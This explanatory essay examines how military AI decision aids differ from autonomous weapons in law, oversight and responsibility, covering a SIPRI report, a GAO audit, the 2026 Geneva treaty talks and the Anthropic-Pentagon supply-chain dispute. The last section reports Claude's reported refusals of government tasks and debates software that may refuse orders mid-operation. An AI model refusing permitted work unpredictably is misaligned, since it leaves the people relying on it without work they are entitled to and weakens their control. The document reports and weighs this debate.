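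None of this depended on what kind of system SMARS was. In the EU, a firm might have argued that SMARS was only a router, but the argument would have failed because SMARS split orders. Under the American rule, that argument would have made no difference, and a firm gains nothing by redesigning a tool to change its classification. But the rule requires "reasonably designed" controls and gives less detail than the EU standard, so a firm may learn that its controls were inadequate only after an expensive failure.

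### Thinner rules for military decision aids

No rule like the market access rule applies to military decision aids, and standalone software that recommends targets doesn't need the senior review required for some autonomous weapons.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, where they execute decisions that people made in general terms beforehand. Decision aids can inform people in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun consider meaningful help with setting goals more an aspiration than a reality.

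An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a person has to believe a decision aid's mistake and act on it before anyone is hurt. This extra step is a good reason for lighter rules on decision aids, but only if the person has a realistic chance of noticing the mistake. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an aid can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

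Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is less clear whether decision aids do. The ICRC argues that they do, because an aid built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare and one that influences how weapons are used is a "method". According to Blanchard and Bruun, governments and experts haven't yet examined the question systematically.

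There was also no international forum dedicated to decision aids when they wrote. They suggested that governments could add aids to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or cover aids only as part of wider discussions of military AI. The first option would draw on a decade of expertise but could overload the talks, since aids are used for much more than attacks. A separate process could go into more detail but would take time and might produce rules that contradict those for weapons. The third option is flexible but would probably produce only general principles.

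Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three options. Their example of the Patriot missile system gives some support to the first, at least for aids connected to weapons. Patriot has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. If one forum wrote the rules for decision aids and another wrote those for autonomous weapons, a crew could change which rules applied by switching modes. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts raises few of the same issues and could be handled in a different forum.

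Within the Pentagon, guidance on responsible AI covers some of the gap. A report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, examined how staff apply it. The GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets or improve tactical decisions, out of more than 300 AI projects in the department. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article, gives the main results:

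- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Identifying a risk can reflect careful work, so the first result isn't necessarily bad. The third is more worrying, because the tenets encourage monitoring. Some projects were at an early stage, though, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Ten answers are also weak evidence about 300 projects. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, the true share of officials who didn't know about monitoring could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

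The tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps staff learn about the tenets, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and define oversight responsibilities more clearly, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

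In a January speech, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That is a serious argument if an enemy would otherwise get better weapons first, but it isn't a reason to leave a project without someone responsible for monitoring it, since a few more staff would slow 300 projects very little.

### Who answers for the harm

The classification also affects whom people blame when something goes wrong. If a missile battery is a decision aid, investigators will naturally start with the officer who approved the shot. If it is autonomous, nobody approved that shot, and some philosophers doubt that we can fairly hold anyone responsible for it.

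In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning can't fully do either. Matthias concludes that society must stop using such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and he rejects three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could behave unpredictably, the commander doesn't control which targets it chooses, and the weapon itself can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

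His argument is about sophisticated weapons that make their own choices, so it applies poorly to most of today's autonomous weapons. For example, the people who lay a naval mine with fixed triggers can foresee what kinds of ship will set it off. The argument is stronger for a weapon that uses learned rules in unfamiliar surroundings.

Even then, a commander can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will happen. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks the wrong target in 2% of engagements, and she orders 100 engagements. She can't know which will go wrong, but she should expect about two mistakes and decide whether the attack is still justified. If nobody has tested the drone properly, she can't make that judgement, and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave her the drone. Someone who agrees with Sparrow might reply that accepting a 2% risk is different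 from choosing to kill a particular person, and that the victims deserve an answer from someone who made that choice. But people firing ordinary artillery accept similar risks, and few would say that nobody is responsible for where the shells land.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. She says the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

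One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice for this. The officer who has ten seconds to approve each target is in a similar position. Calling the software a "decision aid" formally makes her the decision-maker, which could leave her with the blame for an arrangement that made careful decisions impossible.

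The usual reply to both arguments is that organisations and commanders remain liable whatever the software does. This works well in trading, because a firm can pay a fine or compensate its clients even if no single employee understood the whole system. The SEC fined Knight, and the FCA fined Citigroup, without having to prove that anyone intended harm.

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement that humans can't transfer legal responsibility to a machine. But convicting an individual of a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake usually isn't enough. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. No officer faced a court martial, so anyone who believes an individual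 must answer for each death would still see a gap in responsibility.

That gap existed before AI, and learned software may widen it by making mistakes harder to trace. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", in which a weapon's behaviour reflects decisions by many people, from design to use. With a decision aid, the difficulty can begin earlier, because an unexplained output may influence which people or buildings staff investigate.

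Tests of how well operators catch errors can help divide responsibility between operators and their superiors. If an operator misses an error that she had the time and information to catch, it is fair to hold her responsible. If tests had already shown that operators in her position missed most such errors, her superiors should be held responsible for continuing to rely on operators to catch them.

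### The treaty talks in Geneva

The definition of an autonomous weapon will matter much more if governments agree to restrict or ban such weapons. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for the Seventh Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

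The conference instead gave the UN expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that the group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity by not agreeing to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

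Supporters of a treaty argue that users can't reliably predict or limit what autonomous weapons will do. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about accountability and warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly acquire weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference.

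According to a second A News article, major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Opponents of new obligations generally argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate because it already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The United States has also argued, in a 2018 paper for the expert group, that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. If so, a broad ban could prevent armed forces from using weapons that would have saved lives.

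The disagreement is partly about how much general rules can settle. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander must judge whether the attack will be lawful. Blanchard and Bruun point out that this judgement may become outdated if the weapon operates for a long time or its surroundings change. For example, if she launches a drone to search an empty road for six hours, a convoy of refugees might arrive in the fourth hour. Existing law requires her to take feasible precautions but sets no time limit for such a search, and a treaty could add one.

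Even if a commander who couldn't rule out such a convoy was already breaking the law when she launched the drone, as opponents can argue, a specific limit is easier to check than the quality of her forecast. Governments have accepted this reasoning before. In 1995 they added a ban on blinding laser weapons to the convention, although general rules already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

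The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most others support. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can decide by vote, and Stop Killer Robots has named it as an alternative place to start negotiations.

A treaty negotiated outside the convention might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated the 1997 treaty that way, and it has greatly reduced their use, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left it in December 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A consensus agreement might include more of the major powers, but they would have to accept every restriction in it.

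Whatever the expert group produces will probably not cover decision aids, because its work concerns weapons that select and engage targets themselves. If the instrument bans some autonomous weapons but sets no standard for human approval, a government could comply by adding a button that operators press without checking. The group could prevent this by specifying what an operator must know and be able to do before her approval counts.

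### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the distinction between decision aids and autonomous decisions is part of a dispute over which military uses of its software an AI company may refuse. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon later sought permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

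After negotiations failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk to national security, and he issued a formal determination on 3 March. He relied on two laws. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic says that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The company also says the government punished it for expressing those views. The Pentagon argues that Anthropic's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a broader complaint that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, made on CNBC on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms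 ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that the Pentagon's supply chain is full of weapons developers.

Michael's description covers much more than the two uses named in the other accounts. Battlefield management software is often a decision aid, so a ban on it would affect tools that leave every strike to a person, while a ban limited to fully autonomous weapons would not affect those tools. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, but this doesn't establish what the contract allowed.

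"Fully autonomous weapon" is an unclear term for a contract because Directive 3000.09 has no class by that name. If a contract bars Claude from such weapons, Claude could still help run a gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches, unless the term covers any weapon that fires without approval rather than only those that no operator supervises. Under either definition, Claude could recommend targets to an officer who approves each one in three seconds. A supplier that objects to unreliable AI making lethal decisions would need a clause about how people check the AI's recommendations, as well as one about who fires the weapon.

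There are good arguments for and against suppliers setting such limits. A developer may know better than a buyer how often its model fails, and ordinary suppliers can decline work. But a private company doesn't answer to voters for national defence, and a commander can't safely rely on software that may refuse an order halfway through an operation.

The White House's June memorandum requires contract clauses barring companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems that the military uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that companies can make such changes with the government's prior approval. Requiring approval helps weapons reviewers because the version in use is more likely to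 be the one they tested. A company could give up its power to switch off a model and still exclude certain uses by contract. That wouldn't fully satisfy the Pentagon, because training can also make a model refuse some tasks. Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies.

The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on one of the two designations and blocked Trump's wider ban. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

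On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude posed a security risk, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited Claude's reported refusals of government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems.

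Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her distinction matters for other suppliers because the Pentagon can choose another product if a restriction is published beforehand, while a hidden fault could surprise a commander in battle. The majority's concern about unexpected shutdowns is more persuasive if nobody can predict exactly when a model will apply its restrictions.

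On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article drawing on Reuters. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and given its reasons afterwards, and that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked.

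*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic, defence contractors that build Claude into their products risk breaching their government contracts, even if the product is a decision aid that both sides would consider lawful.
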